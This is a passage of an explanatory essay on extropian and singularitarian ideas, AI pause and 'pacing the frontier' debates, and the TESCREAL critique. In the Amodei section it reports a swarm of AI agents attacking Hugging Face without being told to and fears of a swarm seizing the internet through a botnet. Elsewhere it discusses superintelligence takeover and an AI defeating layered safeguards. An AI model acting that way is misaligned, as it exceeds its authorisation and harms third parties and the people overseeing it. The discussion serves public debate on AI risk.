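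The result depended mostly on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the two together beat either alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. In one experiment on telling bird species apart, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. In the same set-up with fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 55%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

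Results also varied by task. Combinations did worse than the better partner alone on decisions. They did slightly better on creative work, such as writing, but that difference could have been due to chance. The experiments also left out tasks that neither partner could do alone, which interested Licklider most. The human made the final choice in nearly all the experiments, and only three gave each partner a fixed part of the job.

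Newer trials have had mixed results. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. METR found in 2025 that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI on projects they knew well, although they thought it had made them faster. Its follow-up in early 2026 suggested a speed-up instead, but METR did not trust the estimate, partly because many programmers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI.

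If the pattern in the meta-analysis holds, amplification by AI works best while the AI is less capable than the person using it. People may keep an advantage in choosing goals and judging results for a long time. But when a machine is faster and more accurate at every part of a task, the result is better without a person's involvement. Licklider foresaw this for the end of his interim.

### The difference in pace

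A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that an enhanced child born today would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. The first large group would therefore start work around 2050, perhaps five IQ points ahead of where they would otherwise have been. The length of the tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, has lately doubled every 3.6 months, and at that rate it would grow more than fivefold during a pregnancy. Task length and IQ aren't directly comparable, and the AI trend may not last, but AI developers can try many designs in the time it takes to learn whether one change to a human embryo has worked.

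Yudkowsky was right in 1998 that enhancing human minds was the slower route to superhuman intelligence. Vinge's judgement that it was the easier route has held up for enhancement through tools, but surgeons and geneticists have not come close to creating a superhuman mind by changing the brain. An extropian who wants to become more intelligent can do a great deal with AI but very little with drugs. For now, most of the available enhancement depends on machines owned by others, who can withdraw access.

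The gap in speed is most serious for Yudkowsky's present position, as he and Soares admit. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that enhancement cannot run alongside an AI race, because even people far smarter than Einstein would need years or decades to solve alignment. If they began work around 2050, AI developers would have to hold back until 2060 or later. A gain of five IQ points would also fall far short of producing a mind beyond von Neumann's. It would matter more across a whole population. If every child gained five points, the share with an IQ above 145 would rise from about one in 740 to one in 260, but nearly all parents would have to use in vitro fertilisation.

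*Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, another forum post, considers the objection that anyone who expects AGI within a decade or two should work on enhancing adults instead of choosing or editing embryos. Both approaches receive some funding. *SFF's HSEE grant round* describes a call for proposals on human self-enhancement from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable funder, and lists brain interfaces and gene editing in the adult brain among the promising areas. An adult method could in principle help people who are already researchers, which would remove most of the delay. No trial has yet shown that gene editing can raise a healthy adult's intelligence.

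## Should the change be hastened, steered or stopped?

Yudkowsky and Soares propose enhancing people first, which would require everyone to stop building more powerful AI for decades. Max More also expects minds far beyond the human level, but he thinks that enforcing such a stop would threaten humanity. The heads of the largest AI companies mostly want to keep building, at a pace that safety work can match. Most people in this dispute have never called themselves extropians or singularitarians, although some come from the same small circle. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes a recent debate between More, Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, who were all active on the extropians' mailing list around 2000.

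### The proactionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, people guard against possible harm from a new activity even before science has shown that the harm is real. Max More's alternative, the proactionary principle, grew out of an online summit that the Extropy Institute held in 2004. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More credits the summit's ten keynote participants, who included Kurzweil and the science journalist Ronald Bailey. In a later draft with the same title (More, 2005), he offered the principle to the mailing list as a replacement for the precautionary principle.

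More argues that people's freedom to innovate is highly valuable, even critical, to humanity, so anyone who wants to restrict a technology must judge its risks by the available science instead of popular fears. They must also consider the restriction's drawbacks, including the benefits it would prevent, and keep it in proportion to the likely harm. The introduction to *The Proactionary Principle* says that precaution biases institutions "toward the status quo". More (2006) added that precaution is biased against human creations and lacks proportion.

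Suppose a new drug has a 95% chance of saving 10,000 lives a year and a 5% chance of saving nobody and killing 20,000 people before doctors withdraw it. On average, approving it now saves 9,500 people in the first year and kills 1,000, a net gain of 8,500 lives. A regulator who waits a year for more tests gives up that gain, but nobody can identify the patients who died waiting. Econlib (2007) identified this idea, which economists call opportunity cost, as the basis of More's whole discussion.

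The example depends on doctors being able to withdraw the drug. More did give irreversible harms priority over passing ones, but he also put immediate threats before distant ones and more certain threats before less certain ones. Extinction caused by a superintelligence would be irreversible, but in 2005 it looked both distant and uncertain, so the first rule raised its priority and the other two lowered it. More also asked for the measure with the highest expected value, which depends on how likely extinction is. Someone who thinks extinction very likely could accept the whole principle and still demand a ban.

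*Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) argues that how much people want to know before acting tends to depend on what they stand to gain or lose. A fuel company profits from drilling early and doesn't bear all the harm from contamination, while the people whose water is at risk would rather wait. This conflict of interest is greater with AI, because a company's owners collect much of the profit if it succeeds, but everyone shares the loss if it fails badly enough.

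In March 2023, Elon Musk and hundreds of others signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Soon afterwards, More published an essay called "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". Wood (2023) objected in *The rise of AI* that the essay seemed to offer only two choices: stopping out of fear or hurrying to get the benefits. The objection is fair, and More's own principle, which calls for proportionate measures, allows choices in between.

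Bailey argued against the letter in Reason (2023), listing failed prophecies of disaster, including a forecast that 75% of animal species would be extinct before 2000. The list is a good reminder that experts exaggerate. But it could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, since nobody would be left to record it.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 among pseudonymous writers, the best known of whom called himself Beff Jezos. Forbes identified him the next year as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In their founding notes, he and a co-author argued from thermodynamics that matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture energy and give it off as heat, and that life, intelligence and markets all do this increasingly well. They wanted people to follow this "will of the universe" by using capitalism and AI to build a civilisation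 that uses ever more energy.

Much of this resembles the extropianism of the early 1990s, with its Boundless Expansion and its trust in spontaneous order, and Verdon named his chip company Extropic. But the shared vocabulary doesn't establish that the ideas came from extropianism. The founders took the idea of "technocapital" from the philosopher Nick Land, and they contrasted themselves with transhumanists because they felt no particular loyalty to biological life. More pointed readers of his newsletter to an essay on the movement in November 2024, so he had noticed it by then, but this doesn't show that its founders had learned from him.

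The two philosophies also rest on different foundations. Max More had stopped describing extropy as a measure of anything, and he wanted evolution to speed up only under the guidance of human values. Effective accelerationists return to a physical quantity and use its growth as their guide. This is a weak argument, because a forest fire also turns stored energy into heat very effectively. The universe's tendency would continue without anyone's support if it were a law, and people who could resist it would still need a reason not to.

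The movement's practical case is stronger than its argument from physics and doesn't depend on it. Supporters fear that safety rules would leave the most powerful technology in the hands of a few companies and governments, and they would rather spread it widely. The investor Marc Andreessen gave their views a larger audience in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), which quotes Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. He also named the precautionary principle as an enemy and argued that any slowing of AI "will cost lives". This resembles More's argument, but Andreessen doesn't credit him.

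### From Nonsuppression to a ban

In 2000 Yudkowsky opposed even regulating nanotechnology, though he expected the technology to cause a war. He now wants governments to ban superintelligence. He had already described the outcome he fears most in the Singularitarian Principles, where he wrote that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of humanity, "so we get broken up into spare atoms". At the time he treated this as one possibility among several, and allowed that the superintelligences might be right.

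In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that a six-month pause was far too little and that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He and Nate Soares developed the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers who train an AI system cannot choose exactly what it will want, and that a superintelligence that wanted something other than what they intended would use the Earth for its own ends, and people would die as a result. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international authority to monitor any collection of more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024, and to outlaw research into more powerful methods. According to Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026), speakers have cited the book in the US Congress and the House of Lords.

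Two of his main premises have survived the change of policy, and four have changed:

| Premise | Around 2000 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible and would decide humanity's future | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone would share the same fate | Yes | Yes |
| Greater intelligence brings better ethics | Probably | No |
| A small team could give a machine the right goals | Yes | Not with present methods or people |
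| The most urgent danger | War with nanotechnology | AI itself |
| Governments could stop the work | No, it would move to rogue states or go underground | Yes, if the great powers agree and use force |

Some of these changes reflect changes in the world. The seed AI of 2000 was a program that a few people could write anywhere, while today's strongest systems need huge data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could at least try to count. Other changes concern his opinion of people. According to Stellar Moments' summary of the recent debate, *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he said he now doubts that even a fully transparent design would be enough, because he thinks people have been clueless with the technology they have.

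Yudkowsky's earlier enthusiasm had consequences he now regrets. Rudolf and Florence's *Positive visions for AI* traces the AI safety movement to a mailing list where he and others discussed an intelligence explosion and aimed to cause one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate the arrival of AGI. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

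### Pacing the frontier

In June 2025, Altman wrote in "The Gentle Singularity", "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected the change to come gradually, with each wonder soon becoming routine. This is very close to More's surge, but Altman did not credit More, so it is only a resemblance. He wanted developers to solve the alignment problem first, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. The event horizon metaphor implies that no one can foresee what lies beyond it, but Altman made predictions about it, including useful robots by 2027.

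The industry's tone changed in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to target it. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

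He linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to a July 2026 open letter of that name. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe, rather than halting all training. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-level access, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and governments would then seek agreement with China. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models were capable enough to be worth studying.

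Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay, but the American and Chinese governments, whose agreement mattered most, did not. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's development.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law. Companies would assess the risks of each model, submit it to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. A "speed limit" would restrict the use of new models to build their successors, and regulators would control the overall pace. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. Regulators could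 also block training when a model's abilities passed a threshold without matching progress in safety, though Amodei gave no values for the thresholds.

Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It chose 14 days for its own speed limit, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. A large training run can take three months. Adding a 90-day wait to every such cycle would roughly halve the speed of progress, while a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by only about a sixth. Even these figures overstate the slowdown, because older models could go on helping during the wait.

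Critics of the plan disagree about what is wrong with it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the company winning the race should set the rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would override some state laws. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would go further, permanently banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until federal rules are in place.

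Amodei can reply that embedded evaluators are useful under any policy, since a stricter agreement would also need people inside the companies to check compliance. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. That promise depends on the company's own judgement, which is what Karpf objects to.

### How likely is disaster, and what does waiting cost?

Yudkowsky thinks that disaster is practically certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods. In the January debate, More asked why many AIs with different training, under different pressures, would all turn against people. Yudkowsky argued that a machine with a thousand goals, none of them friendly, would be no safer for us than a machine with one. This partly answers More's doubt, since machines could have very different goals and all be dangerous, but it assumes that training will not leave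 even a partial concern for people among those goals. Vita-More, on her event page *Human AI*, accuses him of treating a possibility as an inevitability.

More also doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence, because good data was running out and the models had done nothing truly novel. The second reason now looks weak, because AI systems have produced new mathematical results during 2026. Amodei rejects the idea of a fixed probability. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build the machines, and that the right choices can make it very small.

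The estimate matters because delay also causes deaths. Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* claims that giving up such technologies leads to millions of avoidable deaths, and More used the same argument in January. But the calculation used for Yudkowsky's case for speed in 2000 applies here too. About 0.75% of people now die each year, so a year's delay would prevent more deaths among people alive today than it caused if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

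Someone who puts the total risk at 1% would need a one-year delay to remove three-quarters of it, a demanding condition, while someone who puts it at 50% would need the delay to remove only a sixty-sixth. The second person would also accept a much longer delay, provided people used the time well. This calculation leaves out future generations, who would never exist after an extinction, so anyone who counts them has a stronger reason to wait.

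Few people in this debate ignore the benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* summarises Bostrom as thinking it would be tragic never to build AGI, and its writer finds that view common among people who worry about extinction. They mostly disagree about how long to wait.

### Can anyone enforce a delay?

More's most serious objection to a halt is that only a worldwide authoritarian regime could prevent people from developing AI, and that such a regime would itself be an existential threat. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2000. He now imagines that the United States and China agree not to build superintelligence, North Korea breaks the rule, and the two powers bomb its data centres with conventional weapons because they fear AI more than nuclear war. Enforcing a ban this way would require less control over ordinary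 citizens than More suggests, as long as dangerous AI needs large data centres. Sandberg pointed out that AI keeps getting more efficient, which would make violations harder to detect and the necessary surveillance more intrusive.

A slowdown may be harder to verify than a ban. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares a slowdown with the 1963 test-ban treaty, which exempted underground nuclear tests because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. Inspectors can count missiles, but from outside, a data centre training a new model looks like one answering customers' questions. Embedded evaluators would solve this problem only in countries that let them in.

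Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by a serious attempt at an international deal. If China refused, he thinks America should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

Others want companies to stop without waiting for a deal. In November the blogger Scott Alexander argued against this strategy, which he called "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). He supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, and that without one the world would need careful people inside the leading companies. Zvi replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everybody needs a very good reason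 not to stop.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed a middle course in which a company would stop training stronger models, move its staff to safety work and products, and resume if its rivals did not follow. The company would lose months instead of leaving the race, which answers the complaint that one company's restraint only hands the lead to a worse one. Irving admits that a conditional pause is not strictly easier to get than an unconditional one, because the company must act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing.

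### When one error may be final

Max More's philosophy relies on people trying different things, criticising the results and correcting their mistakes. This works when mistakes are small enough to survive and the lessons from one attempt apply to the next. Yudkowsky thinks neither condition would hold. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he says people need only expect that things will not go well "on the first really serious, really critical try", because an AI clever enough to be dangerous will differ from the weaker ones its makers tested.

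Sandberg proposes several layers of protection, none of them perfect. If five independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, all five fail together only once in 100,000. But if a machine understands them well enough that whatever defeats one also defeats the rest, the chance rises to one in ten. Layers therefore protect people far better against accidents than against a more intelligent opponent.

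More has a good reply if the change comes as the surge he expects. Machines would then become dangerous gradually, in many places at once, and people would see many harmful but survivable failures first. The attack on Hugging Face was arguably one of these, and it led Amodei to change his policy. But the attack also supports Yudkowsky's view, because the companies' safeguards failed despite years of warnings about such behaviour. Sandberg thinks AI may lie between computer viruses, which many independent defenders keep in check, and nuclear weapons, which need control from above. Where it lies depends largely on how quickly a small failure could grow into an irreversible one.

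## Forecast or faith, and the charge of eugenics

People who argue about the pace of AI mostly agree that someone could build a superintelligence. Other critics ask where that belief came from. Scholars of religion find an old story of salvation in it, and some critics of the AI industry say transhumanism took its values from eugenics. The extropians and their friends had themselves compared the belief to religion by 1998.

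### Warnings from inside

In his comment on Vinge that year, the physicist and novelist David Brin wrote that people had long hoped to reach a higher state through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline, and that "techno-transcendentalism" added knowledge and skill to these methods. Marxists and Freudians expected their theories to make people happier. Other enthusiasts put their hopes in eugenics, nuclear power, space colonies or encrypted messages. Brin noticed that such hopes often came with contempt for ordinary society and a belief that people could find salvation outside it.

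He then said that he considered a singularity highly likely because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that humanity needed to become wiser quickly. That need is a reason to want a singularity, but it is not evidence that one will come.

Anders Sandberg worried most about the version of the Singularity he called the Transcension, in which people turn into something completely different. He thought it encouraged people to feel helpless before destiny. Many discussions of it ended with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, much as religious believers end an argument with "It is the Will of God". Hanson quoted this warning to Vinge and complained that many of Vinge's fans rebuked people who tried to think further ahead.

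Max More had also noticed the attraction of "Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes", and thought it a reason to examine the idea of the singularity more critically. In More and Kurzweil, he called people who wait for others to save them "Passive Singularitarians". He already knew of too many advocates of very long life who apparently didn't exercise or eat well because they trusted medicine to cure ageing in time. He thought belief in the singularity might have one benefit, which was to replace even less reasonable beliefs.

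Kurzweil shared More's dislike of passivity but defended the wish for salvation. He suggested that people may have it "precisely to anticipate the Singularity", and that religions had hijacked the singularity rather than the reverse. This is a weak argument. Natural selection cannot prepare a species for an event that has never happened, and some Christians use the same reasoning to argue that our longing for heaven shows that heaven exists.

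Yudkowsky's comment on Vinge shows why the others were concerned. He said his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity", and that every intelligent species that survived would go through a Singularity. He called its final stage the "Techno-Rapture", perhaps jokingly. He wrote that if the new minds exterminated people, their reasons would be so compelling that the victims would agree once they were intelligent enough. Religious believers argue similarly when they trust that God has good reasons for allowing suffering. Another commentator, in a reply first written for the extropians' list, saw no evidence that belief in minds we could never understand was "anything more than religious faith".

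### Geraci's comparison

Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, made the comparison systematically. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, took popular science books by Hans Moravec, Kurzweil and others and set them beside early Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The ancient texts included 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. He found three elements in both groups:

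| Element | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Good people suffer in a world full of evil | The body is frail and limits the mind |
| A new world | God establishes a kingdom free of evil | Intelligent machines spread through the cosmos |
| New bodies | People receive glorified bodies so that they can live there | People upload their minds into machines |

According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?*, ancient apocalypses encouraged people facing hardship or persecution. Geraci told the reporter that the AI version replaces God with supposed cosmic laws. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which he extends from the first cells to the singularity, fits this description well.

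The comparison fits some of the other people in this history less well. Vinge thought humanity might die out and did not promise a better world. More denied that any final state existed. Even Kurzweil's story has no day of judgement, because anyone who can get the technology may merge with it, however they have lived. Geraci and Robinson report that Noreen Herzfeld, a scholar of religion and computing, sees advocates of a digital posthumanity as at odds with most of what Christianity promises.

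Geraci also claims that the AI writers borrowed the structure, and in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI* traces the salvation that science promises to Christian theology and the apocalyptic thinking of medieval Europe. That is plausible for writers who grew up in Western culture. But people who fear death and dislike suffering might imagine a painless, endless life on their own, and a resemblance between texts cannot by itself rule that out.

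For *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci also interviewed researchers and users of the online world Second Life. Later ethnographers spent more time with believers. For *On Not Dying* (2020), the anthropologist Abou Farman studied people who hope technology will extend their lives indefinitely. He relates their hopes to tensions within secular thought, in which people are expected to accept death while medicine keeps postponing it. In his account, the wish to live forever need not be left over from Christianity.

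Another anthropologist, Jon Bialecki, described the Mormon Transhumanist Association in *Machines for Making Gods* (2022). Its members welcome Geraci's parallel with religion, which would be more embarrassing to an atheist like More. Mormon teaching already holds that people can become more like God, and the members expect technology to help.

### Does a religious story make a false forecast?

Critics who call the singularity a religion may mean that the story is structured like a religious one, that its believers behave religiously, or that the prediction is false, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

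Comparing texts can settle whether the story resembles a religious one, and Geraci makes a good case that it does in Moravec and Kurzweil. To find out whether believers behave religiously, one has to look at how they treat objections and failed dates, and that record is mixed. Gordon Worley expected most singularitarians to explain a missed date by some disaster, which would protect the belief from almost any outcome. But Yudkowsky publicly abandoned his trust that a superintelligence would be good, and with it the aim he had organised his life around. Max More had rejected the idea of a fixed date from the start.

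Whether the prediction of a technological break in history is false depends on computers, brains and economies, not on its resemblance to religious prophecy. For example, a promise that the blind will see sounds like a miracle from the Gospels, yet surgeons restore sight by removing cataracts. Nuclear war would resemble the fire from heaven in Revelation, but nuclear weapons exist.

Geraci comes close to making the inference anyway in *Engineering Prophecies*, where he writes that the parallels "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines" and suggests that one might doubt the latest promises because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. This record is a fair reason for caution. But unlike the older prophets, Kurzweil relies on engineers rather than God, and Geraci himself acknowledges that Kurzweil and Moravec point to actual technical achievements. Their evidence may be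 poor, as it is for Kurzweil's historical milestones, but one can check it without considering the religious parallels.

The parallel does weaken the number of believers as evidence. Suppose people always take up a salvation story when it is true, and nine times in ten when it is false. Someone who gives the story a 10% chance of being true, and then learns that many people believe it, should raise that chance only to about 11%, because the story would probably have been popular even if it were false. The parallel doesn't affect measurements of computing power, which don't depend on whether anyone finds the conclusion comforting.

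Recent critics are often more interested in how the story benefits those who tell it than in whether it is true. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that talk of salvation and catastrophe together makes AGI seem urgent and unavoidable, "regardless of its technical feasibility", and so helps a few people keep control of it. This argument leaves open whether the forecast is right. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines two essays, by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and finds that they present the decisions of particular companies and investors as the next step in human history, so that anyone who objects seems to be resisting history. This is a useful criticism of claims that AI is inevitable, including Yudkowsky's in 1998, but it wouldn't apply to More, who thought the surge needed hard work and luck and might never come.

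The science writer Adam Becker combines both kinds of criticism in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an ideology of technological salvation that reduces the world's problems to technical ones, suits the businesses of the people who hold it, and promises an escape from every limit, including death. He also argues that exponential trends always end and that Mars would be a terrible place to live. Those two arguments can count directly against the forecasts, but a billionaire's motives cannot, because a belief that benefits its holder may still be true.

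### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once supported longtermism, trace the desire to build AGI to another source. In 2024 they published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the journal *First Monday*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here is a modern programme for spreading through space and re-engineering the universe, and rationalism is the movement around LessWrong. Effective altruism tries to use evidence to do the most good, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future.

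Torres explained in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the two came up with the acronym because naming all the movements each time had become unmanageable. They were writing about influential people such as Nick Bostrom, who had connections with almost every movement on the list.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper, which drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism and histories of eugenics. In outline, Gebru and Torres argue:

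1. The first wave of eugenicists, from Francis Galton onwards, tried to improve the "human stock" by influencing who had children.
2. Some of them developed transhumanism, which became part of a second wave once genetic engineering promised to change people within a single generation.
3. The other movements grew out of transhumanism or share many members with it. They also share its hopes of utopia, its fears of apocalypse and its preoccupation with intelligence.
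4. Discriminatory attitudes from the first wave are still common among them.
5. Rich supporters of these ideas have paid for much of the race to build AGI, which therefore carries the same values into technology.

Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI do not hold these views. Their claim is about what drives the race.

Julian Huxley is the paper's best evidence for the early connection to eugenics. According to a digest published by Globaia, the paper cites his presidency of the British Eugenics Society. His essay on transhumanism fits that interest, since it calls for putting the quality of people before their number. But Huxley had also co-written *We Europeans* (1935), an attack on Nazi racial theory, so he was not a racial supremacist of the Nazi kind. Max More's philosophy also has very different aims and does not include Huxley's population policy.

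For the later connection, they cite Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which lists "dysgenic" pressures. He meant that humanity might become less intelligent because less gifted people had more children, a traditional fear of eugenicists. But he discounted this risk because IQ scores had risen and he expected other developments to overtake such slow evolution long before it mattered.

Gebru and Torres's conclusion about engineering is easier to defend. They want researchers to build systems with a clear and limited purpose, because engineers can test a system built for a defined task but cannot design adequate tests for one that is supposed to do everything. Someone could accept this without having any opinion about Galton, and a developer could reject it without any interest in becoming posthuman.

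### Bostrom's message of 1996

The most damaging evidence comes from the extropians' own mailing list. In a 1996 discussion of offensive ways of communicating, Bostrom wrote "Blacks are more stupid than whites", adding that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, quotes the passage, in which he also used a racial slur to describe how most people would hear the sentence. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reports that he presented blunt wording as objective and found a repugnant statement more appealing if it was logically correct.

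Torres found the message and asked the people in the thread whether it was authentic. In the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres recounts also contacting Sandberg, who apparently warned Bostrom. Bostrom published the message himself on 9 January 2023.

In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the email disgusting and said it did not represent his views "then or now". He said he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He called unequal access to education, food and health care a moral travesty and said it sometimes leads to differences in cognitive ability. He left it to people with more knowledge to say whether genes also contribute to differences between groups. He wrote that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term, but generally favoured wide parental choice, including some genetic enhancement. In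 August 2023 Oxford University ended an investigation, telling him "we do not consider you to be a racist" and accepting his apology as sincere.

Some readers were not satisfied with Bostrom's apology. In *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, a discussion among effective altruists, one commenter could not tell what had changed in Bostrom's opinions, or whether he thought the message was wrong or merely bad publicity. The complaint has some force, because the message included a factual claim, and although Bostrom rejects the message as a whole in his apology, he never says that this claim is false.

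Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* gives one reason to doubt genetic explanations of group differences in intelligence test scores. Jewish soldiers did poorly on these tests in the First World War, but Jewish people scored above average by the Second, and genes do not change that much in a generation.

The message is strong evidence of what a young Bostrom was willing to write, and it shows that someone could post it on that list. It is much weaker evidence about the other subscribers, because nobody moderated the list. Torres has compiled other offensive statements by people in these movements. A collection of the worst examples proves that the attitudes exist there, but showing that they are unusually common would require a survey or a comparison with other groups of similar people.

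### One bundle or several?

In 2023 the democratic transhumanist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher, published "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". The paper argues that the acronym treats a complicated set of philosophies as a single thing promoted by a small elite, and that the left needs its own vision of the future. They made the same case again in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

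The connections Gebru and Torres describe are real and mostly public, and "conspiracy" is too strong a word for what they claim. Nearly all the labels in their acronym could apply to Bostrom or Yudkowsky. But the overlap in members does not prove that the movements share values. Max More built his philosophy on individual choice, while many effective altruists want to maximise total well-being, which might require overriding that choice. Gebru herself said in the Truthdig discussion that the last three movements in the acronym, except perhaps longtermism, do not have to be transhumanist.

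Torres responds to these quarrels by arguing that people who want to accelerate AI and people who fear it imagine much the same future, with digital minds spreading through space, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, quotes Torres as finding the two visions "more or less identical". This argument has some merit, since Yudkowsky still wants people to have an extraordinary future eventually. But people who want to ban superintelligence disagree with people who want to build it this year about the most important practical question, and a label that covers both groups cannot explain why a given company decides to build. For this reason, Brennan asks in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the term is informative at all.

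### Judging an idea by its origin

Even direct descent from eugenics would not show that an idea is wrong. Galton and his follower Karl Pearson, both committed eugenicists, developed the statistics of correlation. Those methods are still sound, and researchers now routinely use them to look for racial bias in AI systems.

An argument from origins can also be made against the critics who use it. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that the attack on these movements repeats theological disputes of the early and mid-twentieth century about determinism and a coming Christian millennium. Even if that history is right, it does not refute Gebru and Torres, just as Huxley's career does not refute More.

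Gebru and Torres can reply that they do not rely on origins alone, since they also argue that the old attitudes have survived. That is the right kind of argument, and history can help critics find those attitudes. If a group treats IQ as the main measure of a person's worth, critics can object to that now, whatever Galton thought. The charge applies only partly to the extropians. Max More always put intelligence first in his list of goals, but the list also included character, freedom and emotional life.

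*Whose Safety?* (2026) develops this side of the argument by drawing on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who held that Western thought presents one kind of person as the model for everyone. The paper argues that a utopia promised to all humanity may in practice leave out Black and other marginalised people. Critics can make that point without tracing where these ideas came from, by asking who designs the systems, who does the badly paid work, and who suffers when the systems fail.

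Others use the same concern to explain why rich people worry about extinction. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports the suggestion that AI is unlikely to harm members of an elite unless it harms everyone else first. This might explain why elites neglect harms to minorities, but it gives no reason to think extinction is unlikely, and extinction would kill minorities too.

### Choice under pressure

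Defenders of enhancement usually argue that transhumanists, unlike eugenicists, do not use state power. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, many of them poor or disabled, without valid consent. More's principle of self-direction rules out such coercion, and so does the Transhumanist Declaration, which affirms a right, not a duty, to use technology on oneself. This is a large moral difference, and it shows that transhumanism has not simply inherited the eugenicists' values.

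Torres thinks that a "liberal eugenics", which leaves the decisions to individuals and parents, would still restrict freedom in practice, most likely through competition. If ten equally good candidates apply for one job, each has a 10% chance. If one takes a drug that raises his chance to 20%, the others' chances fall to about 9%. If all ten take it, each is back at 10%, but they have all paid for the drug and run its risks. No law requires them to take it, but a candidate who refuses will probably not get the job.

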